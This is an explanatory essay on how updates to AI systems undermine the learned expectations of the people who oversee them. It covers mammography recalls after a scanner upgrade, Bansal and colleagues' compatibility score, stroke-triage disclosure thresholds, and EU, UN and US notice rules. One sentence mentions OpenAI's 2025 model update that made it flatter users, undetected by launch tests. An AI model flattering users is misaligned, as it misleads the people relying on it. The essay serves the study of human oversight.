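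When the researchers tried a higher threshold, they found that recalls had jumped suddenly for four machines, each on a different date. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, but the AI had not changed.

| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI reader | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

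The different dates make the upgrade a convincing cause, since a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. The human readers performed about as well as before, so they had no reason to suspect that the new images would cause trouble for an AI. In live use, recommended recalls at a clinic screening 1,000 women a month would have risen from about 80–130 a month to about 240–390.

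The researchers solved the problem by using a separate threshold for each software version. On 45,444 screens not used to set the thresholds, this cut the recommended recalls from 21,929 to 5,896. Of the 303 cancers that the screening service had found, the AI now flagged 277, down from 298. The first human reader had flagged 261.

The study covered one product in one region, and no woman was recalled on the AI's advice. But it shows a gap in the usual way of classifying changes. The equipment maker could have treated its upgrade as an improvement to the machine, and the AI's supplier had no change to report. A hospital would need a rule that any change to the machines that supply data to an AI system also counts as a change to that system.

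Monitoring would also help, because a jump in recalls is much easier to detect than a missed cancer: staff don't need to know the diagnosis. If the AI normally recalls 11% of women and an upgrade raises this to 30%, it will recall about 15 of the next 50 instead of five or six. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the drop in recalls would look like an improvement.

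### Learning in flight

Aviation authorities first ask whether an AI system has finished learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which finish their training before entering service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models the maker has frozen before approval, and leaves learning during operation for later.

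Freezing the model fits how airlines already control software. Mechanics who returned A320s to an older flight-control program in 2025 could confirm the version by reading its part number. If each aircraft had been learning from its own flights, two aircraft with the same part number could have responded differently, and pilots who move between aircraft every day could not have learned how each one responded. After an accident, investigators would also have had to recover the exact state the system was in when it happened.

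Under this approach, a maker can still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a new version. The EU's AI Act is more permissive because it exempts learning that the provider planned in advance.

### When continuous updating is worth it

The best argument for continuous updating is that it repairs faults quickly. A supplier that can release a version in five hours doesn't have to leave users with a known fault until the next quarterly release. Each update is also small, which makes faults easier to trace.

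Continuous updating can also help a system adapt when conditions change, as they did when the mammography machines got new software. But the feedback determines what it adapts to. The AI in that study would have recalled 47 of the 138 women whom the human readers had not recalled and whose cancers were found between screening rounds. If the supplier had retrained it every few hours to agree with the readers, those 47 recalls would have counted as mistakes. The researchers had to wait up to three years for the true answers, because they confirmed that a woman was healthy by checking her next screening.

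Overseers can learn how a fixed version behaves, though the mammography upgrade shows that even a fixed model can surprise them. A fixed version matters more when they rely more on what they have learned. A programmer can read Composer's edit, run it and undo it if it is wrong, so she loses little when the model changes overnight. A nurse who relies on the absence of an alarm has no output to check, so she can judge whether to trust the silence only by what she knows of the system.

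The supplier of the nurse's system could keep training new versions in the background but serve one fixed version until a date agreed with the hospital, except for urgent repairs. The supplier would lose the fresh feedback that Cursor's method depends on, but most of a hospital's useful feedback would arrive too late for that method anyway.

Another option is to let the system change freely until it differs too much from the version the overseers last trained on. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at different outputs in 2% of cases, and each version's output differs from the previous version's in 0.1% of cases. If none of the differences overlap or cancel out, the system reaches the limit after 20 versions. With a new version every five hours, that takes just over four days, so the nurses would need training almost twice a week, and the hospital would have to slow the updates.

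## How an update misleads the people who supervise a system

Nurses would not need training twice a week if they could adjust to each new version on the job, but how easily they adjust depends partly on what they learned from the old one. An overseer's mental model is her learned expectation of when the system is right and when it is wrong. It lets her accept most outputs quickly and spend her time on the doubtful ones. If an update changes which cases the system gets wrong, she keeps checking the cases the old version got wrong, so she and the system together can make more mistakes even though the system alone has become more accurate.

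### Learning when to trust a system

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital soon after discharge. She uses the predictions to decide who gets a place on a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients, which the doctor doesn't know about.

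Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients with each version. The old version makes 50 errors, all about younger patients, and she checks those predictions and corrects every error. The new version makes 20 errors, all about elderly patients, and she accepts every one. The system makes 30 fewer errors, but 20 patients now get the wrong decision instead of none. A real doctor would also have missed some of the old version's errors, so the difference would be smaller.

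The doctor built her mental model of the system by seeing a case, reading the recommendation, accepting or overriding it, and later finding out whether it was right. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people built such models more easily when the system's errors followed a simple, consistent rule. People can keep their expectations even when the experience behind them no longer applies. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people's expectations of AI change, notes that someone who has seen a system do well may expect it to do equally well on a quite different task. The doctor goes wrong because she learned the old version well, unlike the sailors on the USS John S. McCain, who misunderstood controls that nobody had properly taught them.

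### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by having workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, play an online game. The player decides whether each box in a series is defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player either accepts it or presses "compute", which represents doing the work yourself and always produces the right answer.

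| | Player accepts | Player computes |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin is right | Gains 4 cents | 0 |
| Marvin is wrong | Loses 16 cents | 0 |

Marvin starts out right 80% of the time. A player who accepts everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box on average, and one who always computes also earns nothing. The only way to make money is to learn which boxes Marvin gets wrong, such as blue squares, and compute those. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so players could learn only about Marvin and not how to judge the boxes themselves.

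The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, in a different way for each of three groups:

- **Same errors, less often.** Marvin still went wrong on the same kind of box, but made fewer mistakes.
- **Compatible update.** Marvin's mistakes shrank to part of the old set, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares.
- **Incompatible update.** Marvin began to make mistakes on boxes it had previously got right.

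The compatible update raised the players' scores. The incompatible update made Marvin more accurate but pushed scores below the level expected with no update. Scores levelled off again as players learned the new pattern. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned an average of 1 cent per box after the update, up from nothing, but the incompatible update hurt the players who had learned the most about Marvin.

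All three groups received an update, so the no-update level is extrapolated rather than measured in a comparison group. The comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups doesn't depend on this extrapolation.

The game also differs from a hospital. A nurse has expertise that the players lacked, and she may notice that a patient looks ill even when the screen shows no alarm. But the players saw their score after every box, so they could learn from a new error as soon as it cost them 16 cents. A nurse may not learn for days, if ever, that the screen should have shown an alarm, so her old habits could last much longer than theirs.

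People may also be slow to discover improvements. Computing earns nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so a player who always computes blue squares can't tell from her score that Marvin has started getting them right. Similarly, a nurse who has learned to ignore a certain kind of alarm may keep ignoring it after the supplier has fixed it.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues introduced the compatibility score to measure how far an update disturbs what people have learned:

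C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 850, but only 720 of the original 800. The score is 720 / 800 = 0.90. The new version fixes 130 of the old version's 200 errors, leaving 70, but makes 80 new ones. More than half of its 150 errors are therefore in cases where the old version could be trusted.

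The score should be read against the new version's accuracy. The new version here is right 85% of the time, so it would score 0.85 even if its errors were completely unrelated to the old version's, and 0.90 is not much higher. For a model that is right 98% of the time, a score of 0.90 would be alarming, because unrelated errors would give 0.98.

Under the game's payoffs, the 80 new errors could cost a player $16 per 1,000 boxes until she adjusts to the update. If she knew the old version perfectly, she would accept its 800 right answers and earn $32. If she accepted the answers for the same 800 boxes after the update, she would gain $28.80 on 720 of them and lose $12.80 on the other 80, leaving her with $16. The 130 repairs would earn her nothing, since she would still be computing those boxes herself. Once she had learned the new version perfectly, she would earn $34, which is $2 more than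 before the update.

Bansal and colleagues then scored ordinary retrained models. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for someone who goes on to have the outcome, such as dying in hospital, than for someone who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the model predicts | Type of model | Ranking score, old to new | Compatibility score |
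|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Whether a borrower will default | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Whether a convict will reoffend | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will default | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
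| Whether a patient will die in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six models improved, but each got wrong a large share of the cases its predecessor had got right. The worst was a hospital-mortality model, which got 60% of those cases wrong.

A new version that scores 0.40 can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. So either the old mortality model was poor, or the new one ranked patients better but gave more wrong yes-or-no answers, which can happen when the cut-off between yes and no is badly set for it. The old versions were also trained on very little data, so a supplier that retrains a mature model on a few more months of records should get higher scores than these.

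The score also counts every new error equally, whether or not anyone relied on the old answer. If the nurses always examine patients with kidney disease themselves, new errors on those patients do little harm. Bansal and colleagues define a looser standard for individual users, which rules out new errors only when that user trusts the system. But they accept that a developer with many users may be unable to track what each has learned.

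### Penalising new errors in training

Ordinary training ignores the old version. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss on an example. D equals L if the old version got that example right, and zero if it got it wrong. If the developer sets λ to 2, a mistake on an example the old version got right counts three times as much as the same mistake on one it got wrong, so training favors keeping the old version's correct answers.

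They also tried two versions of D that train the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. Both did worse, and one also copied the old model's mistakes.

Over roughly the first half of its range, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. After that, each further gain in compatibility brought a larger loss. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a plain-language account by members of the same team, proposes that developers plot compatibility against accuracy and choose a point. A supplier could show the same plot to a hospital, which is better placed to judge how much disruption its nurses can handle.

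*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user's history. Picking the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but results varied widely and some variants made it worse. On a ward, giving each nurse a personal version would also cause the same confusion between nurses as a staged rollout that assigns versions by user.

### Why developers may not retrain the users

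Bansal and colleagues argue that teaching people about an updated model's new errors, instead of changing the model, is often impractical for three reasons. Developers may update the model too often for busy experts to keep retraining. An update can change the pattern of errors arbitrarily, which leaves people with a lot to relearn. The training is also hard to write, because it is often impossible to summarise the differences between two models in terms people can use.

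The first reason is the weakest, because the developer sets the schedule and can release fewer versions. The other two are real obstacles. "Marvin now gets small red circles wrong" is easy to teach, but the 80 new errors of a sepsis model may share no pattern that a nurse could recognise at the bedside. Practice on examples might help her more than a written rule, but it won't reveal a pattern if there is none. In that case the compatibility penalty is the better remedy, because it reduces the number of new errors she has to learn. Bansal and colleagues see the penalty and user training as complementary.

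The system could also show how confident it is in each answer, so that the nurse can check the doubtful ones whichever version she is using. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, and Bansal and colleagues point out that they often aren't.

### Patients whose rank changes for no visible reason

Even routine retraining can change a clinical model's predictions for individual patients. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) separates two causes, the sample of patients in the training data and chance in the training process. Chance alone can give the same patient a materially different prediction even when the data and settings stay the same. The explanations that some tools attach to a prediction can be equally arbitrary, so a doctor who asks why a patient's risk has changed may get an answer that contradicts the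 one they would have got after another training run.

These shifts may be uneven across groups of people. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis and colleagues (2026) studied repeated retraining on the same kinds of data. According to Siddappa and colleagues' summary, predictions changed more for some sociodemographic groups than for others, which overall measures can miss.

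Siddappa and colleagues simulated an update that added laboratory results to an admission model, and they also looked at patients who had no results. They paired patients who were later admitted with patients who were not, using only pairs in which the old model had correctly given the admitted patient the higher risk. Retraining on the same kinds of data as before reversed the ranking in 4.0% of these pairs, and adding the laboratory results reversed it in 5.7%. At a second hospital the figures were 3.4% and 4.6%. The measure is a version of the compatibility score for rankings, which Ötleş, Denton and Wiens introduced in 2023.

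None of these patients had any new measurements, so a clinician would have found nothing in their charts to explain the change. Age was probably part of the cause. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, so the laboratory results supplied some of the information that age had provided, and the model's weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Patients without tests lost that information and had no results to replace it. The extra reversals largely disappeared when the researchers used a model built from decision trees instead, but untested patients still lost their places on the alert list.

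The updated model had also learned that untested patients are probably at lower risk, which is true on average. Its risk estimates for these patients were more accurate than the retrained model's. The updated model predicted that 26.7% of them would be admitted and the retrained model predicted 33.9%, while 22.7% actually were. For each untested admitted patient who dropped off the alert list, about three admitted patients with tests joined it.

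A hospital might accept that exchange, but its staff would need to know about it. A nurse who had relied on the list to pick out untested patients would have to look for them herself. At the second hospital, Black patients were the least likely to have been tested within three hours, and they had the largest relative loss. Before the update, the list included 14.9% of untested Black patients who were later admitted. After the update, it included 1.6%.

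The study also measured the drawbacks of the compatibility penalty. Adding Ötleş and colleagues' version of it lowered the admission model's ranking score from 0.802 to about 0.790. It raised the share of untested admitted patients on the alert list from 4.2% to 11.3%, still well short of the level with ordinary retraining. The penalty also left more of the old model's mistakes uncorrected. Among pairs of untested patients that the old model had put in the wrong order, the plain update corrected 14.2%, and the update with the penalty corrected about 5.6%. A developer who reports only the compatibility score would hide this loss of corrections.

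Siddappa and colleagues did not test how clinicians respond when a patient's rank changes.

### Whether people notice an update

If people could tell that a system had changed, they might become more careful without a briefing. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people could tell. Their 252 participants used face recognition to look for other photographs of the people in American Civil War portraits. Each participant did eight searches, and the software randomly used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model for each one. From the second search on, participants had to say whether the model had changed since the last one.

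Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases when the model had changed and 62% when it hadn't, even though the new model returned an average of 20 results per search and the old one 378. Most searches used a new portrait, so participants may have attributed the difference to the face.

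People couldn't detect the change of model, but it affected what they did. With the new model, they looked through fewer results and were more willing to accept a candidate as a match. They found 62.6% of the correct matches available to them, up from 56.1%, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. The model had improved much more than that on the researchers' tests.

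The experiment doesn't show how a nurse with a year's experience using one model would do, because no participant used one long enough to learn how it usually behaves. On the other hand, the researchers told participants to watch for changes, and nobody would remind a nurse to do that on a busy shift.

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a website for identifying these portraits. They told them that a new model was available but not how it differed, and let them switch between the two models for two weeks. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They came up with conflicting theories about how the models worked. Some thought the old model gave more weight to soldiers' caps, another suspected that the new one could read writing, and one felt that the old one was slower, although both took the same time. People who are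 told only that a model is new have to guess how it differs, and they may supervise the system based on those guesses.

Asking people whether they trust the new version is a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had participants judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with recommendations from an AI. Halfway through, they changed the AI's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants noticed the change, but there was no reliable evidence that it affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where participants had some prior knowledge, their stated trust and satisfaction changed depending on how well the new explanations matched their existing beliefs.

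*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which studies AI systems that learn from their users' feedback, cites research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues' finding that merely telling users a model has been updated can help restore their trust after it has failed. This is useful if the update fixed the fault, but otherwise the notice may restore trust that the system no longer deserves.

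### Language models

The compatibility score is hard to apply to chatbots because their replies usually have no single right answer to compare between versions. Users still learn to read a chatbot's tone, though. *Rel-A.I* (2024), a study of when people rely on language models, cites two earlier studies of systems that began overconfident. People formed their mental models of these systems early and kept them, so they relied on the systems wrongly over the long term, even after the stated confidence had become accurate.

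This matters for updates that change how a model expresses confidence. Suppose the old version was right 95% of the time when it said it was sure, and the new version says so more often but is right only 80% of the time. A lawyer who had learned to accept such answers would see nothing on the screen to indicate that they had become less reliable. A developer could measure this before release by comparing how often each version is right when it uses the same expression of confidence. The 2024 study didn't test a model update, so we don't know how quickly people would relearn how much to trust the phrase.

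### Briefing before an update or after it

None of these experiments compared briefing people before an update with briefing them afterward. Bansal and colleagues compared kinds of update, Mohanty and colleagues compared models, and Wang and Yin compared explanations. The argument for briefing first is still reasonable, since every case an overseer handles with an outdated mental model is a chance to trust a new error. But the researchers didn't measure how many mistakes an early briefing prevents, or whether a written notice works nearly as well as practice.

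The box-sorting game would be a cheap way to find out. Researchers could give every player the same incompatible update at round 75. One group would read a description of the new errors just before the update, another would read it ten rounds later, and a third would practise on ten unpaid boxes first. If the update caused new errors on 8% of boxes, only 57% of players would see one in the ten rounds before the second group read the description, so the study would need many players. Repeating it with nurses and realistic patient records would cost far more, but could also show whether the nurses still remember the briefing when the first new error appears.

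## Deciding what overseers must be told

If a hospital has 30 AI tools and each supplier updates its tool twice a month, the staff could receive 60 notices a month. A night nurse affected by only three of them would have to find those three among the rest, and she would probably soon stop reading any. If the suppliers announced nothing, she would go on trusting tools that had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley start from this dilemma and also reject the option of not updating at all, so somebody has to decide which changes to announce, when, and to whom.

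### What update opacity is

Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in 2025 for cases where expert users can't say why an updated model gives a different output for the same input. The term concerns the difference between two versions of a model, so it is distinct from the familiar complaint that AI models are black boxes. A doctor may have learned over a year when to trust a model without knowing how it works. An explanation of today's output wouldn't show her why the same input gave a different one last month.

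Ferrario and Hatherley set a modest standard for being able to "say why". The doctor needs to know enough about the update to recognise the reason for the difference, tell a colleague about it and act on it, but she doesn't need a full technical account. They also count changes outside the model, such as a new alarm threshold or a redesigned screen, if these alter the outputs or how users should interpret them.

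They describe three ways in which she can end up without that knowledge:

- The information doesn't exist in a usable form. The supplier may have kept no record of what it changed, or no copy of the old version to compare with the new one.
- The information exists, but she can't get it in time. It may be in a technical file that another department holds, or in a document too long to read while a patient is waiting.
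- She has the information but can't use it. A note that engineers corrected a fault in "feature normalisation" may be accurate and still tell her nothing about which patients to check.

More documentation helps when the supplier never recorded the change, but it makes things worse for a doctor who already has more than she can read.

### A threshold for disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a numerical rule. Before a system goes into service, its provider chooses measures of how well it works, such as accuracy or the effectiveness of human oversight, and divides the possible results into levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measure and the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.90. An update that lowers accuracy from 0.93 to 0.91 leaves the system in the top level, but a drop to 0.89 moves it down a level and calls for more than a notice, perhaps a rollback or a new assessment.

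The disclosure rule covers updates that stay within a level, which a regulator would normally allow without a new assessment. If the measures were b₁ to bₙ when the system entered service and are a₁ to aₙ after the update, the provider must disclose the update when:

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ| > ε

The left side adds up how far each measure has moved in either direction, and ε is the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley offer this sum as a simple option and allow others.

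The figures below are invented and describe a system that recommends whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. Sensitivity here is the share of patients who need a transfer whom the system identifies.

| Measure | Original version | Updated version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity for patients over 75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Share of all patients recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
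| Total | | | 0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the provider must disclose this update, even though accuracy has risen. If accuracy had been the only measure, the distance would have been 0.01 and the provider would not have had to tell the doctors. Yet for every 100 patients over 75 who need a transfer, the system now misses 14 instead of 10. Because the rule ignores the direction of each change, the gain in accuracy can't cancel out the loss among older patients.

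### The stroke-triage case

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an invented hospital network whose system reads brain scans and patient data. For each stroke patient, it recommends treating on site, transferring, or monitoring and reassessing later. Doctors have minutes to decide, so they rely on what they have learned about the system in eight months of using it.

New firmware on the scanners then changes the images slightly. The supplier retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. The updated model ranks patients by risk slightly better overall, and nothing in the update requires a new assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its borderline recommendations flip more often.

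Once the changes pass the threshold, the triage screen shows a banner with the date of the update and the warning "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." One tap opens a summary of which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. A fuller log goes to the staff who manage and audit the system.

The case then considers what could happen without a banner. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps a patient for monitoring who should have been transferred, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was installed, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's scheme, there would be a record that the supplier disclosed the update and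 that the hospital acknowledged it. If the supplier had judged the update too small to disclose, it would be responsible for that judgement, and reviewers could check it.

The banner's wording would need more work, because "may differ" doesn't tell a doctor whether to worry about the patients the system recommends transferring or the ones it recommends monitoring. Telling her only that the system now recommends more transfers could mislead her, because she may conclude that it has become more cautious and trust its "monitor" recommendations more. With the invented figures above, she should trust them less for patients over 75, because the system misses more of those who need a transfer. A better notice would read: "For patients over 75, this version misses more cases that need transfer. Check 'monitor' recommendations yourself."

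Nobody has tried the scheme on doctors, and Ferrario and Hatherley call for tests of how different notices affect the way people use a system. These tests are worth doing before anyone relies on banners, because hearing that a system has been updated can restore people's trust in it whether or not it has improved.

### Setting the threshold

The provider and the organisation using the system choose the measures and the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley want the reasons for these choices written into the system's assessment documents. They give no formula for the threshold because it depends on what the system does and who uses it.

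A supplier could have reasons to set the threshold too high or too low. A high threshold means fewer awkward announcements and fewer hospitals asking to postpone an update. But once the record shows that a hospital acknowledged a notice, the supplier can argue that any later mistake was the hospital's responsibility. The supplier's lawyers may therefore prefer to announce everything, which would bring back the 60 notices a month.

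The hospital should therefore help set the threshold, and both sides should agree on it before any update comes up. Buyers may not think of this on their own. Lugo and Davis found that the US Defense Department's guidance on human oversight of AI is spread across supplementary documents rather than built into the documents its program offices must produce.

Adding up the distances also has practical drawbacks. Ten measures that each move by 0.01 give a total of 0.10, so a supplier that monitors its system more thoroughly will cross the same threshold more often. A measure on a different scale can also outweigh the rest. If the supplier included response time, a rise from 20 to 25 seconds would add 5 to the total. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for rescaling the measures and weighting them differently, but somebody must then decide how many seconds of delay matter as much as one missed stroke.

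Chance can also trigger a notice. Suppose the supplier measures each version's sensitivity on a different group of 100 elderly patients who needed a transfer. Even if the true sensitivity hasn't changed, the number of patients correctly identified will differ by six or more about one time in five, and a difference of six is enough to cross a threshold of 0.05. Testing both versions on the same patients would remove much of this noise.

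A separate limit for each measure would be easier to defend than a single total. For example, the supplier might have to disclose any fall in sensitivity of more than 0.03 for any age group, and any change in the transfer rate of more than 0.05. Doctors could help choose these numbers without knowing any statistics, because each limit refers to something they see at work. The supplier would also know from the breached limit what the notice should be about.

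### Changes that nobody measures

The rule can detect changes only in what the provider measures. In the stroke case, experienced staff notice almost at once that the pattern of overnight alerts has changed. If the supplier doesn't track alerts by time of day, this change adds nothing to the distance. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so a threshold on its test results would not have triggered a notice to users about the flattery either.

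Even good measures can miss changes that offset each other. Suppose the new version recommends transferring 20 patients in every 1,000 whom the old one would have kept, and keeping 20 whom the old one would have transferred. If both versions are right equally often, accuracy and transfer rate stay the same, so the measured distance between them is zero. Yet 40 patients in every 1,000 get a different recommendation, and the doctors can no longer rely on their experience to judge which recommendations to doubt. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, who trusted her system on elderly patients, could be misled by a change like this.

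A separate limit on the share of recommendations that differ between the two versions (0.04 here) would close part of this gap. The staff who noticed the overnight alerts can also provide evidence. If a ward reports that the system seems different, the supplier should compare the versions again and ask what its measures left out.

### Which version to compare with

Ferrario and Hatherley measure each update's distance from the version that first entered service. This prevents a supplier from making a large change in small, unannounced steps. But after the first notice, staff may no longer have the original version in mind. The table shows one measure, the transfer rate, across four updates with a threshold of 0.05.

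| Version | Transfer rate | Notice if compared with the original? | Notice if compared with the last version staff were briefed on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | | |
| Update 1 | 0.33 | No | No |
| Update 2 | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Update 3 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| Update 4 | 0.30 | No | Yes |

Update 3 doesn't change the transfer rate, but a rule that compares each update with the original version still requires a needless notice. At update 4 the supplier returns to the old behaviour, so the rule requires no notice, even though the doctors have by then learned to expect more transfers. The A320 pilots were in a similar position in 2025, when mechanics reinstalled older software without the protections the pilots were used to.

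The last version that staff were briefed on is the better baseline for disclosure. Update 1 still counts towards the total, because nobody has been told about it. For approval, the baseline should remain the last version a reviewer approved, since briefing staff about a loss of accuracy doesn't make the loss acceptable. A supplier would need to compare each new version with both baselines.

The best baseline may differ from person to person. A doctor who was on leave during update 2 still expects a transfer rate of about 0.30, so update 4 changes nothing for her. A doctor who joined after update 2 has never used the original system. If the hospital records who acknowledged which notice, its software could show each person, at her next login, only what she has missed.

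### A notice does not delay the update

The rule determines only whether the provider must disclose an update, not whether the update may go live or whether the notice must come first. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the provider calculating the distance when it releases the update, so the banner could appear with the new version or some time after it.

Some measures are available from tests before release, and the supplier could use them to warn the hospital a week ahead. Others, such as how often doctors override the system, can only be measured in live use, so a notice based on them will always come after the update is running.

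A banner that appears with the new version technically has no notice lag, because the doctor sees it when she first opens the screen. But she may first open it at 3 a.m. with a stroke patient in front of her. Telling the night shift at handover would take the same few sentences and give her time to ask a question.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties for high-risk systems on both the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 13 covers the information and instructions providers give deployers, and Article 14 covers human oversight. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, changes to the instructions, the screen or the procedure for stopping the system may affect its compliance with these articles. An unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification, but the Act does not specify how users should learn about smaller changes.

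Under *Article 26*, published by the European Commission, a hospital that deploys a system must use it according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The 2026 Omnibus left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The article doesn't specify when training must take place or mention updates. The duty is probably best read as continuing for as long as a hospital's nurses oversee the system, so an update that makes their training out of date leaves the hospital in breach until it retrains them. The hospital could argue instead that it met the duty by training them when the system arrived. Even if the duty does continue, the hospital can only act on changes it knows about.

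Article 26 contains one duty to notify staff in advance. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it. The paragraph that sets out this duty does not require employers to tell them again when the system changes.

The hospital must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk. This lets it stop using a system after a worrying update, but only once it has noticed the problem. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on people's rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work, and they must update it if it goes out of date. A public hospital that reorganised its oversight after an update would therefore have to revise its assessment,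 but the article doesn't require it to brief the nurses first.

### Software updates in cars

The rules for cars come closer to requiring notice before a change. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets conditions that carmakers must meet on software updates to have a vehicle type approved. For updates sent over the air, the maker must show that the vehicle's user "is able to be informed" before the update runs, according to the copy in Glama's *UN R156*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists what the information must contain:

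- the purpose of the update;
- any changes to the vehicle's functions;
- how long the update should take;
- which functions may be unavailable while it runs;
- any instructions that help the user carry it out safely.

After an update, the user must be able to find out whether it worked, what it changed, and whether the manual has changed too. One notice can cover a group of similar updates.

The manufacturer must make the information available, but nobody has to read it. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, summarises the requirement the same way. A woman might tap "install tonight" without reading past the first line, and her husband might drive the car to work the next morning without knowing it had been updated. He is the one who needs to know if the new software brakes later than the old.

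It's also unclear whether he would have learned about the braking from the notice. The notice must describe "changes" to vehicle functions, with no minimum size. A maker could reasonably say that emergency braking is the same function as before and the new software just performs it differently. But a small change in when the car brakes may matter more to a driver than a new menu.

The regulation requires competence only when an update needs a skilled step to complete it, such as recalibrating a sensor. Such an update may not go ahead unless someone with that skill is present or in control of the process. This protects the installation, but the regulation has no matching requirement for the person who will drive the car afterwards.

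Officials are still working out how makers should show that they comply. In April 2026 they considered a proposal to revise the regulation's non-binding guidance, including the part on notifying users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

### Notice from US government agencies

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. He proposes that an agency should have to give notice when it makes a "material model change" to a system it relies on for rules or individual decisions. The agency would also have to explain the expected effect and update a "dossier" that documents the system's purpose, tests and versions. Smaller changes would be recorded in the dossier's change log and wouldn't require notice.

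Caputo gives several signs that a change is material. One is that the update shifts the agency's approval rate for applications by more than a preset limit. Another is that the system performs worse for one group of people while improving overall. Replacing the model with one of a different design could also count.

He also includes changes in the system's reasoning, which Ferrario and Hatherley's distance could miss. Suppose a model for disability benefits used to rely mainly on applicants' work history and now relies mainly on medical evidence. The approval rate might stay the same, but an applicant who spent her time collecting old payslips would have prepared the wrong evidence. Caputo suggests that agencies run a fixed set of test cases through both versions and look for changes in the network's internal activity. Methods for doing this are still developing, so an agency might get clearer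 results by altering one fact at a time in each test case and seeing which version's answer changes.

Caputo sets no deadline for the notice, but the reference to an "expected" effect suggests that it would come before the change. For updates that in effect change a rule, he wants a formal process that would normally let the public comment first. His proposal is mainly meant to help the public, Congress and the courts hold agencies to account. The caseworkers who check the system's recommendations would benefit from the same notice, but he doesn't specifically require anyone to brief them.

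### Notice, acknowledgement and competence

A notice and an acknowledgement show that the supplier sent the information and somebody received it, but not that the person can supervise the changed system. If a doctor dismisses a banner with one tap to reach the scan behind it, the hospital's record will look the same as if she had studied the banner for ten minutes.

| Rule or proposal | When must overseers be told of a change? | What must they show? |
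|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | No specific duty for updates | The necessary competence and training, with no check after an update |
| UN Regulation 156 | The user must be able to find out before the update | Nothing |
| Ferrario and Hatherley's rule | When the change passes the threshold, not necessarily before release | Acknowledgement |
| Caputo's proposal | Public notice of a material change, with no set deadline | Nothing |
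| OSHA's standard for chemical plants | Before start-up | Completed training, with a record of how the employer checked that they understood it |

Of these, only OSHA's standard makes people learn about a change before they work with it.

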